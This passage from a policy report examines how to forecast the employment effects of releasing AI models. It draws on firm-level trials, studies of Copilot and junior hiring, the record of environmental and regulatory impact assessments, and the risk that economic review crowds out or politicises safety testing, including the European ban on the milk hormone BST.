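With 100 firms in each group, a trial would fail to detect a true 4-point fall in employment about seven times out of ten. If it found no difference, the data would be compatible with any change from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 5.5. The trial would only have shown that the effect was probably no larger than that, but a developer might be tempted to announce that its model had no effect on jobs.

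The assumed spread may also be too low for some firms. *Volatility and Dispersion in Business Growth Rates* found that in 1978 employment growth varied 3.7 times as much among privately held American firms as among listed ones. If the spread were 40 points instead of 20, a trial would need four times as many firms, about 6,280 in each group.

Slow adoption makes effects even harder to detect. Suppose that after a year the firms with early access are only 20 percentage points more likely to use the model than the others. A 2-point effect on each firm that uses it then becomes an average difference of 0.4 points between the groups, and detecting that takes about 39,000 firms in each group.

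Tern's effect would be much easier to measure. If it cut the number of agents by 12% at the call centers that won the lottery, 44 centers in each group would be enough, assuming the same spread. Good records from before the trial also reduce the number of firms needed. If each firm's past growth explained 30% of the variation, about 1,100 firms would be enough instead of 1,570. A trial is therefore realistic for a product that strongly affects one occupation, but a general model with small effects on many occupations would need thousands of firms.

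### What trials can measure in weeks

Trials that give AI to some workers before others are common and produce results quickly. A study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents and found that AI raised their productivity by 15% on average, according to AI Native Landscape. The data come from 2020 to 2022, so the figure is weak evidence about current models, but the study shows that call centers can keep the records needed for this kind of research.

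Measuring speed alone can overstate AI's benefits. In a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI made customer service faster and improved customers' ratings, but did not resolve their problems any better. Service quality could even decline among the best agents. A trial of Tern should therefore count how many customers have to call back. Otherwise, a call center might dismiss agents because of time savings that later disappear.

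Online retail gives even faster results because each customer can be part of the experiment. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran randomized trials with millions of users and products at a large online retailer. They found a range of effects on sales that a benchmark score wouldn't have shown, from nothing detectable to 16.3%, depending on how much AI added to what the retailer already did.

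Within weeks, a trial of Tern could measure the time saved on each call, the kinds of calls that agents hand over and the share of problems solved. The analysts could also ask managers how many people they plan to hire. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) used planned hiring and dismissals to study how employers respond to new information about AI. Firms that already used AI came to expect weaker employment growth, but also fewer dismissals. Hiring plans are useful because managers make them before payroll records change, though managers may not follow them.

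### What takes longer

Actual hiring takes much longer to measure, as Raymond and Dillon's main results show. They could not assign Copilot by lottery, and they consider such experiments across firms generally infeasible. But all the firms they studied already managed their code on GitHub, under contracts with review dates set before Copilot's launch in January 2023. Buying Copilot was easier at a review than between reviews, so some firms adopted it sooner because their review dates happened to fall early.

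Six months after a review, firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still awaiting theirs. After a year, the gap was 19.3 points, and monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower at the reviewed firms. Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people to 39, among firms that adopted Copilot because of the review. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change.

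The firms did not lay off more people, and their technical headcount showed no measurable change. The missing hires amounted to less than 0.2% of the average firm's workforce each quarter. A trial that measured only total employment would have shown no effect, even though beginners had lost a large share of their openings. Because economic disruption includes blocked entry, junior hiring would be a better main outcome for an assessment than headcount.

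Raymond and Dillon's method is convincing, but it assumes that the review dates affect hiring only through Copilot. If firms also set their hiring budgets around those dates, the budgets could explain the change in hiring. That explanation is unlikely, because they checked reviews from before Copilot existed and found no effect on technical hiring.

Researchers can sometimes assign firms to groups at random by offering something other than access. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. The startups that received this information found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, but their demand for labor did not change. This is encouraging evidence that such trials are feasible, but weaker evidence about jobs. Even with the spread assumed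 earlier, a trial that split 515 firms into two equal groups could reliably detect only employment effects of about 5 points or more, and startups probably vary more than that spread assumes.

Some effects would not appear in a trial no matter how long it ran. If 100 call centers need fewer agents, agents' wages will hardly change, because thousands of other centers will still be hiring at the old rate. Prices may not fall much either until most competitors have Tern. New jobs may appear in firms that are not in the trial or do not exist yet. Manning thinks studying early adopters could give some idea of where new tasks will emerge, but expects this to be harder than measuring effects on existing work.

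Competition between the two groups can also distort the result. If each center with Tern won contracts from a center without it, and so hired 20 agents while the other dismissed 20, the trial would show that centers with Tern employ 40 more agents each than the others, although total employment hadn't changed. The trial could also show a job loss where there was none overall, if the centers that won contracts cut staff and the centers that lost them hired those workers. Raymond and Dillon similarly warn that their results describe individual firms, not the whole economy.

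### Who goes first and who waits

Early partners are a poor guide to the wider economy because of how developers choose them. Anthropic looked for organizations where an attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Nvidia, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Data on hiring at these companies would be of little use for predicting hiring at a dental practice or a regional insurer.

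A lottery makes the firms with early access similar to the firms that wait, but both groups include only firms that applied. Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters of Copilot were larger than other firms and had a higher share of technical workers. A release board could reserve places for small firms and for industries that rarely apply. The lottery would still miss firms with no interest in AI, although their workers are the ones a new model is least likely to affect soon.

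Early access is also worth money, so the firms that lose the lottery have a fair complaint. If Tern lets one call center answer calls more cheaply for six months, a nearby competitor may lose a contract for years. A lottery is fairer than letting the developer favor its best customers, but it doesn't prevent that loss. The developer could instead draw lots for whole regions, so that local competitors get Tern on the same day. This would also reduce the distortion from firms taking each other's business. But drawing lots for 20 regions with 200 call centers between them would provide much less information than drawing lots for each center separately, because centers in the same region share a local economy.

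Firms that wait for a new model will keep using older ones, which makes them the right comparison for measuring the new model's marginal effect, since they would have had the older models anyway. But if half of them bought an equally good rival during the trial, the measured difference would halve, and the trial would need four times as many firms to detect it. Copilot had little competition in large companies during Raymond and Dillon's study, but new models rarely have that long a lead. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Analysts should therefore record which AI products the waiting firms use.

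None of this works for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, including a firm that lost the lottery. Even a plan to publish the weights later may fail. In 2022, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion began by offering access to a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 when the government imposed export controls. Withdrawal is useful if a model turns out to help hackers, but much less useful against job losses, because a call center that has dismissed its agents and rebuilt its systems may switch to a rival product rather than rehire them.

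Researchers can avoid many of these problems by studying when customers buy, without making anyone wait. Raymond and Dillon point out that AI companies routinely sell new products and upgrades through existing contracts with fixed review dates. If Tern's developer shared those dates with independent analysts, they could compare customers with early and late reviews after an ordinary release. The developer could also offer free training to randomly selected customers, much as the startup experiment offered information. Either method would need many firms and probably a year of data. The results would come too late for the decision about releasing Tern, but they could improve the forecast for its successor.

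## What environmental and regulatory impact assessments achieved

For more than fifty years, governments have legally required impact assessments, which are written forecasts of a decision's effects, completed before the decision is made. In the United States, federal agencies write environmental impact statements before they build or license large projects, and regulatory impact analyses before they issue costly rules. Researchers have compared samples of both with what happened afterward, which gives some idea of what a similar requirement for AI models would achieve.

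### How an environmental impact statement works

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a statement for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. Building a dam counts, and so does licensing a private company's railway. A private project that needs no federal money or permission does not. The traditional process has five steps:

1. The agency checks whether the action is likely to have significant effects. Routine actions are exempt, and in doubtful cases the agency writes a shorter assessment first.
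2. It drafts a statement that predicts the effects of the proposal and of the feasible alternatives, including doing nothing.
3. It publishes the draft, and the public and other agencies comment on it.
4. It publishes a final statement that answers the comments.
5. It makes its decision and explains it.

Opponents can then sue, but judges review how the agency studied the effects, not whether it chose well. An agency may therefore pick the most damaging option if it has studied the effects. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

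NEPA requires a report but does not make a project's approval depend on what the report finds. The report can still hold up a project, because a court may void the approval if it finds the report inadequate. The Surface Transportation Board wrote a report of more than 3,600 pages on an 88-mile railway linking Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national network. It approved the railway because it found that the transportation and economic benefits outweighed the environmental harm, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 an appeals court threw out both the report and the approval, and the Supreme Court did not reverse that ruling until May 2025.

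### Economic losses and indirect effects

NEPA offers little help to people who fear only for their jobs. The leading case concerned Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where one of two reactors had an accident in 1979. When the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, residents argued that this would cause severe psychological harm and destabilize nearby communities. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), holding that NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal link to a change in the physical environment. Harm to health can still qualify in some circumstances, as a commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) pointed out.

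That case was about fear, but the same reasoning excludes most job losses. A lower court had already reached that conclusion in *Breckinridge v. Rumsfeld* (1976), when it let the Army cut more than 2,600 civilian jobs at a Kentucky depot without writing an environmental impact statement. NEPA, the judges wrote, "is not a national employment act". Under federal regulations from 1978, economic effects alone did not require a statement, but an agency that was writing one anyway had to discuss economic effects that were connected to physical ones. If a dam blocks salmon and puts fishermen out of work, their losses count, but the losses of call-center agents replaced by software do not, because no change to the physical environment is involved. Storey complains in *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* that Canada's law similarly discouraged officials from tracking important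 economic effects that did not come from a change in the natural environment.

The Utah railway case also limited which effects NEPA requires agencies to study. The appeals court had wanted the board to study the extra oil drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that NEPA does not require an agency to consider projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is approving. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the Court also reaffirmed a 2004 ruling that an agency need not analyze effects it has no authority to prevent.

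Almost every effect of an AI model on employment is a downstream effect in this sense. Tern's developer would release the model, but call-center managers would decide whether to buy it and whom to dismiss. A law on economic assessment would therefore have to state that customers' decisions count and where the analysis may stop, for example whether it covers competing call centers and wages in other occupations. Without a boundary, opponents could always find another effect the assessor had left out.

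The NEPA rules are unsettled, and Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, describe substantial uncertainty for the whole process. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) notes that the White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its government-wide NEPA regulations in early 2025. Agencies now rely on the statute and their own procedures. Courts owe those agencies "substantial" deference, and they no longer have to void an approval while the agency corrects a flawed environmental impact statement.

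### How accurate the environmental predictions were

The most detailed American audit of environmental impact statements dates from the 1980s. Paul Culhane and colleagues drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then picked 29 projects to study in the field, including a nuclear power station, a dam and several highways. The statements for those 29 projects contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter included a number, and only one included a numerical probability. The team gathered evidence on 239 predicted or actual effects and rated how well each matched its statement.

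| Type of effect | Checked | Accurate | Not wrong, but mostly vague | Partly wrong or unclear | Wrong, or harm badly understated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 53 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Biological | 33 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 2 |
| Economic | 65 | 10 | 22 | 29 | 4 |
| Social | 88 | 31 | 35 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 239 | 69 | 85 | 65 | 20 |

Only 29% of the forecasts were clearly accurate, though few (8%) were badly wrong. Most of the rest were so vague that they were hard to fault. For a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, officials predicted that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils, and enrollment could have doubled or fallen without contradicting that forecast.

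Economic forecasts did worst, with 10 of 65 accurate. In another 11 cases, the agency had predicted an economic effect but the auditors found no clear sign of one in the data. In one outright failure, the Army Corps of Engineers justified deepening a shipping channel near Boston mainly on the grounds that larger tankers could use it. After the work was completed in 1977, deep-draft traffic fell from 30 to 50 ships a year to 15 to 25, because the power station that had been their main customer closed. The Corps did not know what a customer would do, even though it knew how deep the channel would be, and an AI developer would face the same uncertainty about its customers.

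Later audits elsewhere give higher and lower figures, partly because they measure different things. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. They could check only 488, and judged 383 of those accurate or nearly so, which is 79% of the predictions they could check and 44% of the total.

*Who's Assessing the Assessments*, in Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports that Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit covered 181 Australian environmental impact statements and found their predictions less than 50% accurate. Buckley's own average was 44%, which measures how close the predictions came to the actual results, not how many were right. For example, if a mine was expected to discharge 44 tonnes of waste and discharged 100, the prediction was 44% accurate. Buckley audited only numerical predictions, so his figure excludes the kind of vague predictions that raised the American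 results.

Assessors have been better at identifying effects than at predicting their size. Culhane's team interviewed people who knew the projects and found only three unanticipated effects, one of them harmful. That count is probably too low, because interviews may miss effects that nobody noticed. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, concludes in *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often overestimate or underestimate its size. It adds that they tend to hide their uncertainty, partly to look confident and avoid challenge.

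### Length, delay and changed decisions

Federal agencies wrote 10,475 impact statements in NEPA's first decade. The regulations set a normal length of under 150 pages, but in 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality reported that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. Statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline by law and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects.

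Agencies write long statements partly because they fear losing in court, where an omission may force them to start again. Hogan Lovells reports that in the railway case, the Supreme Court urged agencies to write shorter statements and criticized judges for micromanaging agencies. Environmental review does not cause all of the delay in projects. Two coal-fired units at Colstrip, Montana, became a standard example of delay because construction began about a decade after the 1973 application, but pollution-control technology and demand for electricity also changed during that decade.

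The effects of impact assessments are hard to show because nobody can observe what an agency would have decided without them. Reviews covering several countries have found that assessments often change a proposal and sometimes lead to stricter conditions, but seldom stop a project. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) argue that assessments force a "hard look" at a project's effects and help the affected parties coordinate. They also report the criticism that this view is unrealistic because it assumes officials will weigh the evidence and choose the best option regardless of politics.

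The best results in Culhane's audit were for promised measures to reduce harm, which agencies generally carried out. Near Boston, the Corps had to blast rock close to petroleum tanks, and promised that the vibration at the nearest building on shore would not exceed half an inch per second. It hired a contractor to measure every blast. Over 36 days of blasting, one reading exceeded the limit, at 0.53 inches per second, which was about the same as the 0.52 the contractor recorded when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor in one of the houses.

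### Cost-benefit review of regulations

American regulators must also forecast the effects of their own rules. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, including its effects on employment. Unless a statute says otherwise, the agency must conclude that the benefits justify the costs, and a White House office can send the rule back if it disagrees. The analysis therefore has more power to stop a rule than an environmental impact statement has to stop a project.

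Circular A-4 is the guidance document for these calculations. The Biden administration revised it in 2023. In January 2025 the White House (2025) ordered officials to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version, though President Trump kept Clinton's order. The 2003 circular discounts future effects at annual rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 circular used 2%. A benefit of $1 billion in 20 years is worth $673 million today at 2%, but only $258 million at 7%. The 2023 version also let agencies give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. The three-month delay of Tern in the earlier example would have passed if each dollar saved for an agent counted for more than $1.67, so the same forecast could support opposite decisions under different presidents.

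Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, supports updating Circular A-4, with some reservations. Since 2025, the administration has focused more on removing rules than on refining regulatory analysis. Agencies must eliminate ten existing regulations for each new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026).

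When forecasts of what rules will cost have been wrong, they have mostly been too high. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared predictions with later estimates for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. It counted a prediction as accurate if the later estimate fell within its stated range or within 25% of it. By that standard, the agencies overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, underestimated two and got five right. There was too little evidence to judge the other six.

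Innovation explains part of the error. Before the United States made power stations hold tradable permits to emit sulfur dioxide, industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions ran as high as $1,500 a ton. By early 1999 a permit cost about $150. Sulfur-removal equipment worked better than engineers had assumed, and plants found they could burn more low-sulfur coal. In the sample, agencies overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that relied on prices or tradable permits, which let people find the cheapest way to comply.

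Some rules cost less than expected because firms didn't comply, which meant the public got less protection too. Errors can also cancel out. If an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, and 200 plants spend $100,000 each, its forecast of the $20 million total is correct even though both of its estimates were off by a factor of two.

Forecasts of benefits have been no more reliable. Resources for the Future, the research institute where Harrington and colleagues worked, later checked the benefit forecasts for 22 rules or requirements. Regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25%, underestimated those of six and been fairly accurate about the other six, according to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*.

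The direction of the error seems to depend on who makes the forecast and who can object. Harrington and colleagues contrast regulation with public works, where forecasts usually err the other way. Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York's infrastructure, is said to have deliberately understated costs to win approval, then asked for more money once construction had begun. In eight American cities, local officials grossly overestimated ridership on new rail lines and underestimated the lines' costs. Both the officials and their contractors wanted the projects. A regulator, by contrast, faces companies that complain loudly if it underestimates their costs. A developer forecasting the effects of its own model looks more like the rail officials, which is another reason to have someone else make the forecast.

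### Forecasts of jobs gained and lost from a rule

An agency estimating a rule's effect on employment usually starts with the work the rule creates, such as installing filters. It then estimates whether the regulated firms will employ more or fewer people once they have paid for the equipment. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency predicted that its limits on mercury from power stations would create 46,000 temporary construction jobs and 8,000 long-term jobs at utilities.

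The second figure drew on *Jobs Versus the Environment* (2002), a study of four polluting industries by Richard Morgenstern, William Pizer and Jhih-Shyang Shih. The study found about 1.5 additional jobs for each extra $1 million of environmental spending. At that rate, a rule costing $2 billion a year would add about 3,000 jobs, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

Hardly anyone has compared such forecasts with later payrolls. Harrington and colleagues left job losses out of their comparison because they could not get figures for individual rules, although they thought the losses were probably quite small. Such a comparison would be difficult anyway, for the same reason economists could not see Tern's effect in national unemployment data.

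Even a correct estimate of the net change in jobs can hide large losses for some workers. In *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (2013), Reed Walker followed workers in industries that came under stricter air pollution rules in the 1990s. The average worker lost a total of about 20% of one year's pay over the following years, and nearly all of the loss fell on people who left their employers. If one worker in five had left, each would have lost roughly a full year's pay. Those workers could not have learned what they stood to lose from a forecast that 3,000 jobs would appear elsewhere. An assessment of Tern should therefore estimate how many agents will lose their jobs and what they will probably earn afterward, not just the net change.

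### How far a model resembles a dam

Engineers can map the area a dam's reservoir will flood and identify the people who will lose their homes. No similar method can identify the people a general AI model will affect, because its customers decide what to use it for, and many have not decided when it is released. Tern is closer to a dam because it does one kind of work and its buyers are easy to list.

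The "do nothing" alternative to a dam is roughly the present landscape, which a surveyor can measure. The alternative to releasing Tern has to be forecast, because a rival may release an equally good model if Tern's developer withholds it. That forecast has to cover what competitors will sell and how quickly firms will adopt it. An assessor who predicted the world with Tern perfectly could still get Tern's marginal effect wrong by misjudging what would happen without it.

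NEPA also developed as a check on the government's own decisions. It applies to private projects only when they need federal money or permission, and no federal law requires permission to release an AI model. To require similar assessments of AI models, Congress would have to create a license or put a duty directly on developers. Public comment would also be difficult, because publishing a draft assessment months before a launch would reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and people outside the company would be commenting on a model they could not try. California already makes developers publish safety information when they release a frontier model, which suggests that disclosure can be required without a comment period beforehand.

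AI companies can release new models much faster than agencies complete environmental reviews. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026, or about one every two months. At that pace, it would release about 25 more models during an environmental review of average length, and about a dozen within the two-year deadline for reviews that Congress set in 2023.

Environmental law has a partial remedy for this. An agency that expects to approve many similar projects can write one statement for the whole program and then a much shorter document for each project. For AI, an independent body's forecast for the whole industry could serve as the program statement, and a developer would add a few pages on how its new model differs from those already covered. Under NEPA, an agency can rely on a program statement for five years before it has to reconsider it, but the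 AI body would probably have to revise its forecast at least every few months.

One advantage of rapid turnover is that a developer releasing several models a year could learn from each forecast before making the next, unlike the builder of a single dam. But repeated forecasting does not guarantee better forecasts. Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of the cost per unit of pollution had become no more accurate after 1981, when White House review expanded, although forecasts of how much pollution the rules would cut did seem to improve. Agencies were not required to check their old forecasts and had little desire to, since the results might embarrass them.

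### What stayed useful when the forecasts were wrong

Culhane concluded that NEPA had exposed federal decisions to close scrutiny from the public and other agencies, and that this benefit depended little on how many numbers a statement contained. The forecast about St. Paul's schools was too vague to be useful to an auditor, but a parent could learn from it that enrollment was falling and that there was room for more children. Tern's developer could similarly help people by publishing which kinds of call the model handles, what it costs per call and when customers will be able to buy it. A union could use those facts even if it distrusted every forecast based on them.

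But not every disclosure is adequate. Officials declared that there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a firing range next to a housing development in Virginia. In April 1983, a few dozen stray rounds from a visiting military police unit hit several houses and yards. The officials would have served residents better by saying that the risk was small but that nobody had measured it.

Comparing alternatives can also be useful even when the forecast is poor. Suppose Tern's developer could sell the model as a replacement for agents or as an assistant that drafts their answers, and an assessor expects employment to fall by 6% with the replacement and 2% with the assistant. If twice as many call centers adopt it as expected, the true figures might be about 12% and 4%, but the assistant would still lead to fewer job losses. The comparison fails only if the error affects the options differently,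 for example because managers use the assistant to dismiss just as many people. Like any attempt to steer AI toward helping workers, the comparison also has to be made while the developer can still change the product.

Monitoring has been the most neglected part of the process. *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process* (Ahammed, 2007) calls monitoring and auditing two of its weakest areas worldwide. Culhane's team could find adequate numerical data for only 53% of the effects it examined, and the gaps were worst for effects on the physical and biological environment, which NEPA exists to protect. Economic data were easier to find because governments collect them anyway. AI assessments lack a record of which firms use which model, but a developer could agree before release to share its own customer records.

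Storey argues that follow-up should ask whether a project achieved what people wanted, as well as whether it matched the forecast. Tern's developer might promise to require call centers, by contract, to give agents three months' notice before replacing them. An inspector could check at each call center whether agents got that notice, without knowing whether employment would otherwise have fallen by 1% or 15%. Similarly, the contractor near Boston could measure each blast without a theory of the local economy.

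## Whether economic review would crowd out or politicize safety evaluation

Critics can raise two objections to an economic review before release. First, it could crowd out safety evaluation by using up staff, time or attention that the evaluation needs. Inspecting call centers to check whether they gave their agents notice would not have this effect. Second, the review could be politicized if companies, unions or officials shaped the findings, or what follows from them, to suit themselves.

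Crowding out and politicization can occur separately. If a developer asks its safety testers to write a chapter on jobs, it may lose a week of testing without attracting any lobbying. If a government hires new economists for the review, its safety testers may all continue their work, but ministers could still press the economists to change their findings.

### How measured work drives out unmeasured work

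The standard economic theory of crowding out comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which covers workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect creative thinking and good writing.

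In a simple version with two tasks, the worker's pay is:

pay = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

Here b is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results of the two tasks, and a₁ and a₂ are the rates the employer pays per unit of each. Suppose an hour is equally tiring on either task and adds one unit to that task's result. The worker will then spend it on the task with the higher rate. If the employer can't measure the second task, a₂ is in effect zero, and any reward for the first task draws effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed salary with no bonus can then be the best contract, even when the first task is easy to measure.

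Recognition, like pay, can draw testers away from the work that most benefits the public. Suppose a safety tester has ten free days before a release. A day spent searching for unknown dangers is worth 5 units to the public but earns the tester only 1 unit of credit inside the company, because the tester finds nothing to report on most days. The company then asks the tester to run a test of office work as well. A day on that test is worth 2 units to the public but earns 3 units of credit, because it produces a score for the system card.

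The public gets 50 units of value if the tester spends all ten days searching, but only 20 if the tester spends them all on the office test to earn credit, even though nobody has cut the safety budget. If the company stopped rewarding scores and asked for eight days of searching and two of testing, the total would be 44. Real testers care about more than credit, so few would abandon the search completely, but the incentive would still shift some of their time to the office test.

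Safety testing could also crowd out economic review. Testers can know the same afternoon how many harmful requests a model refuses, but nobody can score a jobs forecast until payroll data arrive a year or more later. A team responsible for both would be tempted to neglect the forecast. A benchmark of professional work gives a quick score, and a high score helps sell the model. Under pressure, a team might therefore reduce economic review to the benchmark and do less of both the forecasting and the open-ended search for dangers.

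### How little time and money testers have

Crowding out matters more when testers have little money to spare, as at the US government's testing center. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). At an assumed $250,000 per specialist, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The forecast for Tern in the earlier example cost $5 million, which is half of the American center's annual budget but only about 6% of the British one's.

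The center is also short of management attention. It lost its director within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November, the head of its parent institute was serving as acting director in addition to his other job. If the center also had to forecast employment, a part-time director would have to supervise that work too.

Large developers have far more money, but even they can't easily use it to get more time with a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release. SecureBio, for example, had eighteen days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Any other work due in that period competes for the same access, and often for the same engineers who set up the tests.

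Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants outside evaluators to work inside companies throughout development, with the same access as employees. Its main reason is that some of the worst risks arise long before release, but the change would also spread the evaluators' work over more time. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a minimum period for safety testing. A company would file a fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then wait before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

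A fixed wait would stop a developer from shortening safety testing to make up for time spent on an economic review. But the developer could still ask the safety testers to spend part of that time writing about jobs.

### Separate people, shared tests

The obvious reply to the crowding-out objection is that economists and safety testers are different people. A labor economist hired to study call centers would not otherwise be testing whether a model can help make a virus, and a biosecurity expert would be a poor judge of the demand for phone support.

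Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports dividing the work among different people. In their model, an employer does best to make one person responsible for each task, with one worker handling the easily measured tasks and another handling the rest. The employer can then reward the first worker for results without distracting the second. An AI developer applying this would have different people run scored tests, whether about jobs or safety, and search more openly for dangers. But the theory assumes that the tasks can be separated, and a chief executive's attention can't be divided between two people.

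Some tests can also serve both safety and economic review. Suppose a test measures whether a model can run a software project for a full day without help. Safety testers can use the result to judge whether the model could automate AI research or carry out a long cyberattack, and an economist can use it to judge which programming tasks firms might hand over to it. If the test takes 60 person-days to build and run, and the economist needs another five to interpret the result, the economic review adds about 8% to the work.

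Safety testers and economists want to know different things, which limits how much testing they can share. Safety testers want to know the most a model can do, so they use versions without safeguards and try many times. An employer cares about what the released version does on an ordinary attempt, what that costs and how long a person needs to check it. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts might be dangerous to a hospital's computer network but useless to its billing department. Economists would therefore need some separate test runs, though far fewer than a new set of tests would require.

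Whether economic forecasting crowds out safety evaluation depends more on when the forecast is due than on how many tests it requires. A forecast used to decide whether a release may go ahead has to be ready beforehand, when testers are busiest, but one meant to inform the public can come out on the day of release or a month later, using results the safety team has already finished with. An economic report with its own staff, its own budget and a later deadline should take very few resources from safety evaluation.

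### Why job effects attract lobbying

Separate budgets don't keep economic review from politicizing safety evaluation. Companies lobby over safety rules too, and Stan reported that a lobbyist was involved in the Senate's talks on a bill limited to catastrophic risks. But no trade association will argue that a model should help terrorists, whereas job effects draw organized groups with respectable arguments to both sides.

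On the earlier figures, a three-month delay would cost Tern's developer and customers $1 billion. Spending $10 million on lobbying would pay for itself if it raised their chance of avoiding the delay by just over one percentage point. The agents' union would lobby for the delay. So might the companies that sell the older software Tern would replace, and they could present their own interest as concern for the agents.

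Several governments have considered economic effects when deciding on new products or mergers, and their experience shows how doing so affects technical review.

### The milk hormone and the fourth hurdle

Bovine somatotropin (BST) is a hormone that cows produce naturally. In the 1980s companies learned to make it by genetic engineering, and injecting cows with it could increase milk production. A British minister told Parliament that the European Commission estimated a productivity gain of 5% to 20% (Hansard, 1999). More milk was unwelcome in Europe, which already had a surplus and used quotas to limit production.

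European regulators judged veterinary medicines by their safety, quality and efficacy. *Up and Down the Pecking Order* (Dunlop, 2007) describes how Ken Collins, who chaired the European Parliament's environment committee, proposed adding a "fourth hurdle" covering social and economic risks and consumers' concerns. Collins wanted manufacturers to know the rules in advance. The Commission's agriculture department was sympathetic, but its industry department preferred to keep the three criteria and the right to depart from them in unusual cases.

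The British government opposed a fourth hurdle. The junior agriculture minister, David Curry, told Parliament that nobody had managed to devise an objective test of this kind (Hansard, 1989). It was also hard to isolate the effect of one product, since the average British cow's milk yield had risen by 27% from 1970 to 1988 without BST. Assessors have the same difficulty isolating the effect of one AI model. Curry accepted that the economic questions were legitimate, but wanted farm policy to deal with them. A few months later, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, told Parliament that no other criterion matched the existing ones in value and objectivity (Hansard, 1990).

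Opponents replied that the decision was already political. The Labour member Ron Davies said that the other eleven agriculture ministers in the European Community had all disagreed with Britain that June. Farmers' unions and the Milk Marketing Board also opposed BST. Davies accused Gummer of declaring on television, before scientists had gathered the evidence, that there was no evidence of danger. If so, politicians were trying to influence the science in favor of the product as well as against it.

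In 1991 the Community's veterinary experts found that BST met all three criteria, but they cautioned about mastitis, a painful udder infection, and recommended monitoring. An ethics panel that the Commission had consulted also found BST acceptable. Dunlop writes that the Commission didn't welcome this news. It stressed that the veterinary opinion wasn't binding and argued that the recommended monitoring would be impractical. BioWorld reported that ministers extended the ban through 1993 on the basis of a report on BST's economic effects. Industry critics had told BioWorld that such a ban would be the first to rest only on social and economic reasoning, and a director at Monsanto, one of the manufacturers, warned that it would drive research investment out of Europe.

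The official reason for the European ban on bovine somatotropin (BST) had changed by the time it became permanent. In *The Future of Bovine Somatotropin in the European Union*, van Berkum, Bijman and colleagues (1996) had expected public attitudes and economic effects to decide the matter. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 17 December 1999* (1999) relies instead on a new scientific report, which found that BST increased mastitis, foot and leg disorders, and reactions at the injection site. It mentions neither public attitudes nor economic effects as a ground for the ban.

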